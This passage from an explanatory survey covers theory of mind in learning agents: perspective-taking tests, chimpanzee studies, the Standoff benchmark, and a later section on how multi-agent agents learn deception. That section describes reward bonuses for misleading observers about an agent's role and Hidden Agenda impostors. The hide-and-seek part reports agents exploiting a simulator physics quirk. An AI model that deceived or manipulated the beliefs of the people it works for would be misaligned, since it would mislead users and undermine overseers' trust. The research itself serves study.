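Labash and colleagues separated the visual judgement from the navigation by training similar networks on the correct answers, without any movement. Networks with allocentric vision exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those with egocentric vision reached only about 83% after twenty. But egocentric agents did better when they had to walk to the food. The researchers suggest that these agents can use simple heuristics, such as moving forward when the food is ahead. An agent's score in the full game may therefore depend more on how easily it can navigate than on how well it can judge what its rival sees.

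Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which concerns *what* another person sees, from level 2, which concerns *how* it looks to them. Children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tests without training on them. Labash and colleagues were cautious about what their best agent had learned, and proposed the name "level 0" for an agent that shows level 1 behaviour only after extensive training on the same task.

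Whether the dominant sees the food depends on where the food is (25 cells), where the dominant is (the remaining 24) and which of four ways it faces, which gives 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so 20 million steps of training contain at least 200,000 episodes, an average of at least 83 for each arrangement. The final test used the same arrangements as training, so in principle a network could have memorised the answer to each one.

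### When is a rule about position a shortcut?

Aru and colleagues, including Labash, proposed that agents might solve this task with a shortcut based on position and orientation. They also listed possible shortcuts for several other tasks. The last column of the table gives a situation in which each shortcut should fail.

| Task | Possible shortcut | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for food | Positions of the food and both agents, and which way the agents face | A wall stands between the rival and the food |
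| False-belief gridworlds | Positions of objects and distances between them | The observed agent sees an object move, then walks out of sight of it |
| Covering three landmarks | Starting positions of agents and landmarks | A teammate starts in the same place but heads somewhere else |
| Hanabi | Statistical regularities in play | The partner is a stranger with other conventions |

For competitive feeding, the word "shortcut" is debatable. Write *d* for the dominant's position, *u* for the direction it faces and *f* for the position of the food. On a board without obstacles, an agent with a 180-degree view sees the food when

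(*f* − *d*) · *u* ≥ 0.

If the dominant faces east, for instance, it sees food in its own column or further east. This rule is about position and orientation, but it also correctly describes what the dominant sees. Even someone with a perfect theory of mind would have to use the same facts, because nobody can look through another's eyes.

Aru and colleagues reply that a human who judges what someone else can see can usually also imagine that person's point of view. But they acknowledge that adults also fall back on heuristics, especially when they are busy with something else. If humans and networks both sometimes use a simple rule, then finding such a rule in a network does little to show whether it can take another's perspective. A better test is how far the network's ability extends beyond the situations in which it learned the rule.

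One way to test whether an agent has learned perspective taking or only the formula is to put a wall between the dominant and the food. The dominant could no longer see the food, but the formula would still count it as seen. Another is to give the dominant a 90-degree field of view, so that it misses food at its side that the formula counts as visible.

Memory is a harder case, because no rule about the current board can account for what a rival saw earlier. Suppose the dominant sees the food and then turns its back. The formula now gives "not seen", but the dominant still knows where the food is. Labash and colleagues' agent would still be rewarded for eating the food, since its reward depended only on what the dominant could see at that moment.

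These tests have to be fair to the agent. An agent that has never encountered a wall can't know that walls block sight, so its failure would be weak evidence about perspective taking. It could first train on boards where walls block its own view but never come between the dominant and the food. Labash and colleagues' agents already receive a map of which cells they can see, so they could learn that walls block sight. The test would then be whether they apply this to the dominant the first time a wall blocks the dominant's view of the food.

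### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Researchers had the same dispute about the chimpanzees. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) repeated and extended the original study in eight experiments with seven adult chimpanzees. The subordinate chimpanzees again got more hidden food than visible food. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli point out that this doesn't require perspective taking, because once the dominant has taken the visible piece and left, only the hidden piece remains.

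Which piece the subordinate goes for first is better evidence, and on this measure Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli consistently failed to replicate the original finding. The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams measured a choice. Hare and colleagues judged which way the subordinate was heading, while Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli recorded which piece it reached for or touched, because their chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door.

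They also tried barriers that did not block the rival's view. Even the chimpanzees that tended to approach the hidden piece first did not distinguish these from barriers that blocked the view. We would expect this if the chimpanzees liked to eat next to a barrier, regardless of what the rival could see.

In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference for hidden food again, but only in some settings. They argue that the space is critical, perhaps because it affects how intensely the animals compete. This could explain the failed replication, but not the result with the barriers.

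A follow-up study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), tested whether subordinate chimpanzees also take into account what a dominant rival saw earlier. The food was on the subordinate's side of two opaque barriers, so the dominant could not see it when the contest began. In some conditions the dominant had watched the experimenters hide it. Subordinates were more likely to approach the food when the dominant hadn't seen where it went. A behavioural rule such as "stay away from food that the rival was facing when it was put there" can still explain this result.

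Open University's *Chimpanzees’ understanding of perception and knowledge* summarises the reply by Josep Call and Michael Tomasello. They accept that behavioural rules might explain any single experiment, but they think the experiments together are strong evidence that chimpanzees understand that others see and know things. They argue that this explanation is simpler because it covers every experiment with one assumption, while a sceptic has to propose a new rule for each.

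*Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, describes a stricter standard set by Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, who count only behaviour that the animal could not have produced without inferring a mental state. Scrub jays hide their food again if a competitor watched them hide it the first time, and they keep track of which competitor saw which hiding place. This behaviour doesn't meet the standard, because a jay needs only to remember which bird had its head turned towards which place, which it could see directly.

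The argument from simplicity is weaker for trained agents than for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is unlikely to have a separate rule for every arrangement of doors and barriers, since it has never met most of them. A network that has practised each arrangement 83 times could well have learned a rule for each. But researchers know everything a network has experienced and can choose what to leave out of its training, so the dispute is easier to settle for networks than it has been for apes.

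### Tests that a behavioural rule should fail

*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks from research on humans and animals, with the aim of turning them into gridworlds. Most of the tasks cover preferences, perception, intentions, knowledge, beliefs or deception. Subjects can pass many of them by following a simple rule. In the knower-guesser test, for example, one person hides food while another is out of the room, and both then point to where they think it is. An animal that follows the pointing of the person who stayed may understand that seeing leads to knowing, or may just prefer people who stay in the room.

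The goggles test is much harder to pass with such a rule. The subject first handles goggles that look opaque from a distance but up close are either opaque or see-through. The subject then watches someone else wear them and has to act on what that person can see. Karg et al. (2015), who adapted the test for chimpanzees, describe an earlier version with infants and blindfolds. Infants who had worn an opaque blindfold were less likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult than infants who had worn a see-through trick blindfold. Both groups saw the same adult in the same kind of blindfold, so a rule about the adult's appearance or behaviour could not have produced the difference.

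A gridworld version could use walls of two colours, one of them see-through, and change which colour is see-through from one episode to the next. The agent would learn which is which by standing behind each wall, and would then have to judge what a rival behind one of them can see. Michelson and colleagues left this test out of their first environment because learning from a handful of observations within an episode is demanding.

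In another of the 21 tasks, no rival is present. A raven hides food while recordings of other birds play behind a closed window with a peephole, which the raven has already learned about. The raven can't see a head or eyes, so it can't use a rule about which way the competitor is facing.

Michelson and colleagues chose competitive feeding as their worked example. In their gridworld version, the subordinate watches while food appears behind one barrier and, in some conditions, moves to another. A door in front of the dominant is open or closed at each stage. There are four basic conditions:

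- **Informed.** The dominant sees where the food goes.
- **Uninformed.** The dominant's door is closed, so it sees nothing.
- **Misinformed.** The dominant sees the food in its first place, but the door is closed when it moves.
- **Control for misinformed.** The food moves while the dominant watches.

The misinformed condition is a false-belief test in which the subject acts instead of answering a question. But the subordinate can pass all four conditions by following one rule, which is to take the food if the rival's door was closed the last time the food appeared or moved. This rule treats ignorance and false belief alike, which is correct here because the food is safe to take in both cases. With only one piece of food, the subordinate therefore has no reason to work out where a misinformed rival will go.

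Penn and Povinelli proposed a more systematic version with two pieces of food, several buckets and at least eight scenarios. The subject first learns to find food alone, then learns to give way to a dominant rival that knows where everything is, and only then meets rivals that have missed something. The test depends on this order, because a subject that had already practised with ignorant and mistaken rivals could have learned a separate rule for each kind.

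### Standoff

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) tests neural networks on a gridworld form of this version. Five boxes stand between a learner and an opponent. A large treat and a small treat go into two of the boxes and may then change places or move to other boxes. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. At the end, the opponent goes for the largest treat it knows of, and it wins if both go for the same box. The learner should therefore pick the best treat that the opponent won't take.

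In one trial, the learner has to work out which box the opponent's false belief will lead it to, because knowing whether the opponent missed something isn't enough. The large treat goes into box 2 while the wall blocks the opponent's view. The wall disappears and the small treat goes into box 4. The wall returns, and the two treats swap places. The opponent has never seen the large treat and thinks the small one is in box 4. It will go there and get the large treat by accident, so the learner should take the small treat from box 2. A learner with the rule "take the large treat if the opponent doesn't know where it is" would also go to box 4 and lose.

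Michelson and colleagues generated 47,040 trials and sorted them by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. They trained a recurrent network by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, giving it the correct box after each trial. These labels gave the network more information than a reward would, but did not include the opponent's beliefs.

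The network reached at least 97% accuracy on whatever kinds of trial it was trained on. When it was trained only on trials with no opponent or a fully informed one, as in the first two stages of Penn and Povinelli's procedure, it did not generalise well to ignorant or mistaken opponents. Michelson and colleagues concluded that their networks tended to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

This failure isn't surprising. A network can avoid every mistake in training by choosing the large treat when there is no opponent and the small treat when there is a fully informed one. Its training includes no examples of what an opponent does after missing something. A chimpanzee at the same stage would have a lifetime of other encounters to draw on.

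Some networks were trained only on opponents with the same kind of belief about both treats, whether true, false or absent. They were then tested on opponents that were right about one treat and wrong or ignorant about the other. Their accuracy on these new opponents was generally near perfect when the correct treat tended to be the same size as in training, and low otherwise. So the networks carried over the answer from training rather than working it out from an understanding of the opponent. This failure is harder to excuse, because they had already met all three kinds of belief and only had to combine them.

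Michelson and colleagues note that chimpanzees seem to tell informed, uninformed and misinformed rivals apart when there is one treat, but not when the rival knows about one treat and is wrong or ignorant about another. The networks did not show this pattern, since mixed cases like these were not consistently harder for them to transfer to than uniform ones.

### Which part fails to transfer?

When a network is trained end to end, it is hard to tell which step it has failed to learn. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda therefore divided the Standoff problem into modules in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. Some modules work out what the learner sees, believes and decides, and others do the same for the opponent. With hand-written rules in every module, the system solved every trial. The researchers then replaced modules with small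 neural networks, mostly one at a time, and trained them using only feedback on whether the learner's final choice of box was correct.

They trained each version on simple trials and tested it on complex ones, which included every trial with a misinformed opponent. The module for *when the opponent can see* transferred worst. Systems with a learned version of this module chose the right box in only 40% to 52% of complex trials, compared with 20% for random choice.

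The module for *what the opponent believes* did better. Once its training included opponents that were ignorant in simple ways, it generalised to the complex trials. This is some evidence that belief tracking can be learned, because the module handled false beliefs it had never trained on. But the hand-written modules gave it a correct record of what the opponent had seen, and the designers had decided in advance to represent the opponent's beliefs separately. An agent that teaches itself theory of mind would have to work out for itself what the opponent has seen and develop its own separate representation of the opponent's beliefs.

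Michelson and colleagues regard judging what others see as a core challenge for theory of mind. In Standoff, however, this takes hardly any geometry, since the network only has to detect whether there is a wall in front of the opponent. The difficulty may come from the training. When the opponent is fully informed, a module that always outputs "it can see" leads to the correct box every time, so a network trained on such trials gains nothing by detecting the wall, just as an agent gains nothing by distinguishing partner types that call for the same response.

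Perhaps an agent could learn about its opponent's view from its own. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) tested this by making the learner use the same networks for itself and for the opponent. Sharing networks did not consistently improve performance on new trials. One difficulty was that the learner always had a clear view, so it never experienced missing an event. Hiding random moments from it during training helped with recognising treats but not consistently with the rest. The paper also lists role reversal among the approaches it compared. An agent that sometimes plays the opponent would experience missing a swap itself.

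Even a network that transferred perfectly in Standoff might be tracking only what it should do about the opponent, rather than what the opponent believes. The probe in Labash and colleagues' agent had the same ambiguity. Michelson and colleagues describe a Standoff setting that could resolve it by reversing the value of the opponent's choice, so that the learner earns the most by going to the same box instead of avoiding it. This changes the correct action without changing the opponent's beliefs. If a network represents those beliefs separately, a probe trained under one set of rules should still work under the other, and the network should need to relearn only what to do with the information.

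Tracking beliefs may also take more resources than its benefits justify. Michelson and colleagues cite 2025 work by Tadeg Quillien and Max Taylor-Davies, who found that an agent with limited resources does better to track what others *know* than what they *believe*. Such an agent records whether its rival knows where the food is, but not where a mistaken rival thinks it is. Their model reproduced patterns in the test results of primates and young children. This simpler record is enough in a contest over one piece of food, but it fails in trials like the one with the swapped treats, where the opponent's mistake leads it to the box the learner wants.

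## Does learned deception require a model of the victim's beliefs?

In Standoff, the opponent holds a false belief because a wall hid something from it. An agent can also give another agent a false belief through its own behaviour, and if that earns reward, training will make the behaviour more likely. Whether such a deceiver must represent what its victim thinks depends partly on what counts as deception.

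### Deception with and without intent

On the traditional definition, you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, attribute this definition to philosophers including Mahon and Carson. An intention to cause a false belief is an intention about someone else's mind, so an agent that deceives in this sense has theory of mind by definition. Lying is a special case, which *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines as uttering something you believe to be false with the intention that someone else come to believe it.

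The traditional definition excludes fireflies and butterflies, which have evolved to mislead predators or prey without intending anything. To include them, many researchers use a functional definition, which Fallis and Lewis take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A sender deceives a receiver if:

- the sender sends a signal;
- the signal misleads the receiver;
- the sender benefits from misleading the receiver.

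A signal misleads the receiver if it moves the receiver's probabilities away from the truth, even without creating an outright false belief. The benefit to the sender separates deception from accidents, because a process such as natural selection, or reward in reinforcement learning, will reinforce a misleading signal that helps the sender. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar definition from Bond and Robinson (1988), who describe deception as false communication that benefits the communicator.

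*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the functional definition to AI systems. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver's resulting belief conflicts with the signaller's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action does or could benefit the signaller. This definition is meant to avoid claims about intention, but applying it still requires knowing what the signaller believes. For a network with no identifiable beliefs, it is easier to compare the receiver's belief with the facts.

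Under Skyrms's formal definition, a signal is misleading if it raises the receiver's probability for anything false. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be type 1, 2 or 3. It is type 2 and truthfully signals that it is type 1 or 2. The receiver's probability for type 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the signal counts as misleading, even though its probability for type 2, the true type, rises just as much. Fallis and Lewis argue that this definition is too broad. An agent that only withholds information may leave others ignorant without misleading them.

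The functional definition leaves open how the sender manages to deceive. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic* argues that successful lies require theory of mind, on the grounds that children who lie better also do better on stories that test theory of mind. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) mentions stronger evidence from an experiment in which teaching children theory of mind led them to deceive. But children start to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three, younger than any child who passed Wimmer and Perner's false-belief test.

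According to the Open University's summary, Heyes points out that associative learning can produce deception. An animal may learn that a certain behaviour gets another animal to do something useful, without understanding that the other has a false belief. Evolution can produce deception even in simple robots. Li and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Dario Floreano's group in which teams of robots competing for food spontaneously developed ways to mislead their rivals.

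### How often to bluff

Poker offers a simple calculation. Suppose the pot holds 1, and a player with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one can bet another 1. The opponent can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet. Calling a bluff wins the pot and the bet, a gain of 2. Calling a strong hand loses 1. If a proportion *q* of bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1.

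This is zero when *q*, the fraction of bets that are bluffs, is 1/3, so the opponent then gets the same average result whether it calls or folds. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold to a bet, and if it bluffs more often, the opponent should always call.

Suppose the bettor has a strong hand half the time. If it bets with every strong hand and half the weak ones, one bet in three is a bluff. If the opponent always folds to a bet, the bettor wins the pot in three-quarters of hands, earning 0.75 on average. If the opponent always calls, the bettor wins 2 in half of the hands and loses 1 in a quarter of them, again earning 0.75 on average. A bettor that never bluffs earns only 0.5 against an opponent that has learned to fold.

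These bluffs fit the functional definition. The opponent's probability that the bettor has a strong hand rises from 1/2 before a bet to 2/3 after it. When the bet is a bluff, this change makes the opponent's belief less accurate, and the bettor profits if the opponent folds. The bluff works even if the opponent knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs. Yet the bettor's whole equilibrium policy consists of two numbers, the probability of betting a strong hand (1) and the probability of betting a weak hand (1/2).

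Knowing how the opponent plays can still help. Against an opponent that calls only 20% of bets, the player should bluff with every weak hand, which raises its average payoff from 0.75 to 0.90. But to do this, the player only needs to estimate how often the opponent folds, without representing what the opponent thinks.

### What expert game programs calculate

Poker programs have used this kind of reasoning at a much larger scale. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) notes that counterfactual regret minimisation has succeeded in games with hidden information, citing work by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm. Their programs Libratus and Pluribus beat leading professionals at two-player and six-player poker.

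In counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself. At each decision point, it adds up how much more each action would have earned than the policy it was following, then favours the actions with the highest positive totals. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average policy approaches an equilibrium. In the simplified poker game, the program would learn to bluff with half of its weak hands without representing why bluffing works.

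Some poker programs calculate beliefs. Libratus and Pluribus searched ahead during play, which required estimates of the hands that players might hold. Such beliefs are central to ReBeL, a later program. It keeps a probability for every hand each player could have, including its own hand as seen by someone who can't look at its cards. In effect, it calculates what a reasonable opponent should believe. But its designers built in this calculation, which assumes that the opponent knows ReBeL's policy. It therefore allows for an opponent who is wrong about the cards, for example after a bluff, but not one who is wrong about how ReBeL plays.

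DeepMind's DeepNash learned by self-play to play Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other. It reached the level of expert human players and learned to bluff without searching ahead or calculating explicit probabilities for the hidden pieces. Its network may have learned to represent the opponent's pieces or even the opponent's beliefs, but its bluffs alone are not evidence of either.

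Alon and colleagues call deception learned by trial and error "model-free", in contrast to model-based deception, which targets another agent's inferences. They note that model-free systems are sometimes easy to trick.

How well such programs play does not show how much they represent about hidden information. *SkyNet* (2026) used linear probes to compare an ordinary card-playing agent with one designed to be aware of beliefs. The probes were scored by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. They recovered the number of face-down cards well from both agents, with scores of 0.75 to 0.85. The best score for the total value of the opponent's hidden cards was only 0.168, from a representation in the belief-aware agent. The same representation was the only one with a positive score for the agent's own hidden cards. So even a belief-aware agent may encode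 hidden cards only weakly, and a card's value is a fact about the world, not about what the opponent thinks.

### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) gave an agent a direct incentive to change what others believe. The main scenario of their game, Rescue the General, has four blue soldiers, one red and one green on a map. The blue soldiers know which direction the general is in, and at least two of them are needed to drag him to the edge of the map. The red soldier has to find and kill him, and the green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. All the soldiers have a limited view, and only red can see which teams the soldiers around it belong to, while the others have to infer this from behaviour.

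The method, Bayesian belief manipulation, rewards red for actions that make an observer less likely to think it is red. For each action *a*, it works as follows:

1. Red estimates how likely a soldier of each role *z* would be to take this action in the situation the observer thinks red is in. Call this *π_z(a)*.
2. Red estimates the probability *P(z)* that the observer currently gives to each role.
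3. It divides the action's probability for a red soldier by its average probability over all roles: *ρ* = *π*_red(*a*) / Σ *π_z(a) P(z)*.
4. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies its probability that the soldier is red by *ρ*.
5. Red earns a bonus of −log *ρ*, which is positive if the action hides its role and negative if it reveals it.

For example, a blue soldier that has seen nothing yet might use the team sizes to give another soldier a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Suppose red soldiers walk towards trees 10% of the time, green ones 60% and blue ones 10%. The weighted average is 20%, so *ρ* is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. A red soldier that walks towards a tree therefore lowers the observer's probability that it is red to 10% and gets a bonus of 0.69. If red soldiers fire their guns 60% of the time in this situation and the others 10%, *ρ* is 3. Firing raises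 the probability to 60% and brings a penalty of 1.10.

The first step takes account of what the observer knows. Aitchison and colleagues give the example of a red soldier shooting at a general that a blue soldier can't see. If blue doesn't know the general is there, the shot need not reveal that the shooter is red. The method depends on such differences in knowledge. If an observer knew exactly how red soldiers behave and what this one could see, the average of log *ρ* over red's own actions could never be negative, so red could not earn a positive bonus on average. It can only if the observer misjudges red's situation or habits, or if red misjudges the observer.

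Red learned to earn a high bonus, but the effects on its opponents were less clear. Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without. At the end of training, the average probability that blue soldiers gave to players' true roles was 0.617 ± 0.08 with the bonus and 0.707 ± 0.07 without it (95% intervals). A blue soldier that knew only the team sizes would have scored 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left blue worse off than having no observations. However, the two intervals overlap, and the first includes 0.659.

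The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and 10 is a win, so red still lost most of its games. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually did just as well.

These agents did not teach themselves to model beliefs. A separate deception module produced the estimates for the bonus, and it learned from the other agents' actual predictions about red's role. Like the belief-prediction bonus of Oguntola and colleagues, this comes close to teaching theory of mind outright. Aitchison and colleagues discarded the module after training, and they don't report any probes that could show whether the remaining policy network had learned to represent what others believe or had just acquired habits, such as staying near trees.

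Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less valuable to red than they expected, or too hard to discover. The green soldier, however, became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red's imitation of green had made blue hostile to soldiers that looked green. If so, the green soldier could learn to deceive without representing blue's suspicions. It only needed to learn that blue attacked it less when it behaved differently.

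### Deception without a bonus for it

Bayesian belief manipulation always pushes an agent to hide its role, even where revealing it would help. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) instead trains an agent, D-BOS, to hide or reveal its role depending on which earns more task reward. Like Bayesian belief manipulation, D-BOS estimates the probability that an observer gives to each role the agent might have, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. A second network learns to predict the task reward from the observers' beliefs. Training then adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to beliefs with higher predicted reward over the next several steps. The agent therefore learns to hide its role when it earns more from an enemy being mistaken about it, and to reveal it when it earns more from a teammate recognising it.

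Sane and colleagues report that D-BOS outperformed Bayesian belief manipulation and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in hidden-role games. The largest gains came in games that mix cooperation and competition, where an agent may need to hide its role from some players and reveal it to others.

D-BOS's designers also prove that if an opponent's behaviour depends on the agent only through the opponent's beliefs about the agent's role, the agent needs to influence only those beliefs. With three possible roles, two probabilities are enough to describe each observer's beliefs, since the third follows from them. An agent might find such a compact summary useful if it had to discover it, but the designers built it into D-BOS. In most of their games, the agent also used its own observations as a stand-in for what an observer thinks it sees, so it did not separately model what each observer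 had missed. It learned to estimate each observer's perspective only in Avalon, a game of secret allegiances.

### When the target expects to be deceived

Alon and colleagues studied an agent that deceives another purely to earn more reward, and a target that reasons about the deception. A buyer enters a maze with an apple at one end and an orange at the other. It walks to one fruit and eats it, and its reward is the value it places on that fruit minus the distance it walked. A seller watches, works out what the buyer seems to prefer and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

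Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. For simplicity, suppose everyone always takes the best option, although Alon and colleagues' buyers choose partly at random. A naive buyer gets 9 − 8 = 1 from the orange and 1 − 2 = −1 from the apple, so it takes the orange. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for it. The buyer gains about 1 more by buying at that price, for a total of about 2.

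A buyer that models this seller buys the apple at a loss of 1 to make the seller believe, falsely, that the apple is worth between 2 and 10 to the buyer. Given that belief, the prices that earn the seller the most on average are 5.50 for the apple and 4.50 for the orange. The buyer then buys the orange, gains 4.50 and ends up with 3.50 instead of 2.

A seller with a deeper model knows that such a buyer takes a nearby apple almost regardless of what it prefers, so it learns almost nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the orange instead, this seller takes that as strong evidence that the buyer likes oranges and raises the price. Alon and colleagues measured this scepticism by how far the seller's beliefs moved after it saw the buyer's choice. This seller's beliefs moved less than the naive seller's, and hardly at all when the buyer took a very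 close fruit.

An even deeper buyer, which models the sceptical seller, keeps up the ruse even though the seller no longer believes it, because in the example it earns −1 + 4 = 3 by taking the apple and at most about 2 by taking the orange. The buyer is then hiding its preference rather than misleading the seller about it. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning may level off.

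In related simulations, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* found that overly cautious agents suspected an honest partner of trickery and lost reward as a result.

The buyer-seller task doesn't reward deception itself. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to theory of mind combined with conflicting interests, since neither alone would produce this kind of planning. But they built the nested models into their agents, so their simulations show how an agent that models beliefs would deceive, not that reward would lead an agent to develop such a model. A simpler agent could learn the rule "take any fruit within two steps" from experience with naive sellers and get much the same result.

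### What emerged in Hidden Agenda

Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play *Hidden Agenda*, a game based partly on *Among Us*, without giving them a built-in model of others' beliefs or a reward for deception. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while an impostor tries to stop them by freezing them with a short-range beam. Only the impostor knows everyone's role. The players gather to vote when another crewmate witnesses a freezing, or after 200 steps without a vote. For 25 steps, they can see one another's votes and change their own. A player with at least half of the final votes then goes to jail.

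Each member of the winning team earns 4 points, and each member of the losing team loses 4. The impostor also earns 1 point for each crewmate it freezes, and crewmates earn small rewards for handling fuel. Kopparapu and colleagues trained the agents ten times, for a billion steps each time. In five runs, the impostor came to win mainly by freezing crewmates. The crewmates came to win mainly by voting in three runs and by collecting fuel in the other two.

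Some of the impostor's behaviour looks like deception, such as learning to freeze only isolated crewmates. But freezing someone in front of a witness triggers a vote that may end the game, so reward alone could teach the impostor to avoid witnesses. Acting out of sight also keeps the crewmates ignorant without giving them false beliefs.

Kopparapu and colleagues describe one episode that is a stronger candidate. The impostor stayed close to the pink crewmate and tried to freeze it but failed. In the vote that followed, the group could not tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed the pink crewmate. The impostor benefited from a false belief, but nothing in the episode indicates that it had planned to create one.

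Kopparapu and colleagues examined what the crewmates represented. During training, an extra network learned to predict every player's role from each agent's hidden state, using the true roles as labels. In the runs where the crewmates went on to win, these predictions improved early. By the end of training, they were about equally accurate in all three patterns, presumably because the impostor had also improved. Because training rewarded accurate role predictions, their accuracy is not evidence that the representation emerged by itself. In all ten runs of a standard agent without the extra network or a related training aid, the impostor ended up winning by freezing the crewmates.

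The same agent was also always the impostor and always played with the same four crewmates. Player colours were random, but the crewmates could still have learned to recognise that agent's habits instead of inferring hostile intentions. In any case, the predictions concern players' roles rather than their beliefs. Kopparapu and colleagues report no test of whether the impostor represented the crewmates' beliefs about it.

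### How to catch a belief-tracking deceiver

A good test would change only what the victim knows. In the fruit task, the experimenter could lower a curtain in view of the buyer, so that the seller can't see the buyer's first choice. A buyer that had learned about curtains elsewhere and planned around the seller's beliefs would take the orange immediately, because it would lose 2 points by taking the apple and mislead nobody. A buyer with a habit of taking nearby fruit would keep taking the apple until further training changed the habit.

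Rescue the General allows a test that also depends on memory. Suppose one blue soldier saw red shoot at the general and another did not, and red later meets each of them alone in the same place. Red has nothing left to hide from the first but could still fool the second. If it keeps up its disguise only in front of the second, it must remember something about what each soldier saw. But it might just be following a rule about who was present when it fired, so the test would also need a causal intervention on its record of the soldier's belief.

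Fixed-rate bluffing, DeepNash and the impostor in Hidden Agenda are not evidence of belief tracking, because reward for misleading or hidden behaviour is enough to explain them. Methods from Aitchison, Sane, Alon and their colleagues do calculate what a victim believes, and use the result to choose or reward actions. Their work suggests that an agent can benefit from tracking beliefs when it deceives, but in all three cases the designers supplied the means of tracking them.

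## What has open-ended training with many agents shown?

The impostor and the crewmates in Hidden Agenda learned at the same time, so each side kept changing the problem the other had to solve. Researchers call a series of problems that agents create for one another an autocurriculum. If the series went on long enough, it might come to include problems that an agent can solve only by tracking what a rival believes. Theory of mind could then develop without anyone designing a task for it.

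### How learning co-players create a curriculum

Designers can also vary an agent's training themselves. Mon-Williams and colleagues did so with their 36 kinds of cooking partner, but those partners never improved, so a learner that worked well with all of them had little left to learn. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) says that, in general, specifying a task in advance limits the skills an agent can gain from it. In self-play, the opponents stay at about the agent's level, and nobody has to think of the next problem.

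The series can still stall if the game allows only a limited number of strategies or if the agents reach an equilibrium, as when both players in matching pennies choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Training can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors and take turns learning the best reply to what the other currently does. If the first plays rock, the second learns paper, the first learns scissors, and the second learns rock. Each change beats the opponent's current strategy, but the third brings back the strategy they started with. Baker and colleagues warn that reward alone can't show whether agents are improving evenly or have stagnated. When one side's gain is the other's loss, both sides can improve a great deal while their average rewards stay the same.

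One remedy is to save old versions of the agents and keep training against them, so that the current agents must still be able to beat them. This also exposes agents to different types of partners, which they may benefit from telling apart.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. A team of one to three hiders plays against a team of one to three seekers in a space with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can drag the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

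An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. After that, the hiders earn 1 when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. No reward depends directly on using the objects.

Each agent has a recurrent memory and sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. All the agents use the same network weights, but each acts on its own observations. During training, a second network that sees the whole world estimates future rewards, but the agents don't have access to this network when they play.

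The agents went through as many as six strategies, each a response to the one before. The episode counts are approximate.

| Strategy | Appears after | What its success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | The start | Where the opponents are and what they can see |
| Hiders lock boxes together into a shelter | 25 million episodes | Whether the shelter has gaps |
| Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter | 100 million | Where the ramp and the shelter are |
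| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million | Whether seekers can move a ramp |
| Seekers ride a box to the shelter | 380 million | A quirk in the simulated physics |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still | Whether any box is still loose |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. But an agent standing on a box can grip it and move both itself and the box. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" to the shelter.

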